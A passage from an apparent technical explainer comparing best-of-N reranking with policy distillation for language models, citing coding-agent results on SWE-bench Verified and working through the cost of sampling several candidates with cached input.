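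A distilled policy also produces a reply without a score. The system therefore can't decline to answer when the best candidate is poor, show a prewritten refusal when all candidates break a rule, or use more candidates for a risky message. Distillation makes forbidden replies rarer, but only a check at inference time can stop one the policy has already written. A developer could keep the rule model to score the single reply, which would take far less compute than scoring eight.

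Reranking a distilled policy may also improve replies less than reranking the original, because training tends to reduce the variety of replies. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured this effect on programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. They propose rewarding the policy for the best of $k$ attempts instead of the average attempt, which improved the best-of-$k$ result by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods. That kind of training suits a developer who intends to keep reranking better than distillation, which optimises for a single reply.

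### Parallel sampling in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent examples of selection with a scorer come from coding agents, whose attempts are long, so each candidate takes a lot of compute. The standard test for them has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a system close to filtered best-of-N. The company's agent, OpenHands, makes several attempts at an issue, discards those that fail tests, and submits the remaining attempt with the highest score from a trained "critic" model. It solved 60.6% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 66.4% with five, a gain of about 2.5 points for each doubling of N. Newer models score well above both figures, but the 5.8-point gain from five times as many attempts is still informative.

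Other systems select in stages. CodeMonkeys, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, generated ten candidate edits per issue, used tests written by the model to narrow them to three, and then ran a separate process to choose among those. It solved 57.4% of the issues for about $2,300, or $4.60 per issue.

Some newer methods combine attempts instead of scoring each one separately. Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* describes an April 2026 paper by Joongwon Kim and colleagues, who summarise each attempt, compare attempts in a knockout vote and use the summaries to guide further attempts. This raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.9% to 77.6%.

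The evidence about the laboratories' own use of parallel sampling is less direct. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) compiles Anthropic's published results but leaves out "high-compute parallel-sampling results" because they aren't comparable with the rest, which implies that Anthropic has published some. The model reseller WaveSpeedAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as using "parallel test-time compute" at $180 per million output tokens, six times the price of standard GPT-5.5. That label comes from the reseller, not OpenAI, and it doesn't establish that the model uses best-of-N, since a system can also merge parallel attempts or take a vote among them.

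OpenAI's newer prices are $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Pro and $10 for GPT-6, but the fivefold difference is not the price of extra candidates because these are two different models, Astra and Sol. Eight candidates need not cost eight times as much as one, because they can share the same stored input. GPT-6 costs $2 per million input tokens, or $0.20 if the system has already processed and stored them. With an 1,100-token input and 50-token replies, one reply would cost 0.27 cents. Eight would cost 0.77 cents before scoring, just under three times as much, if seven of them reused the stored input.
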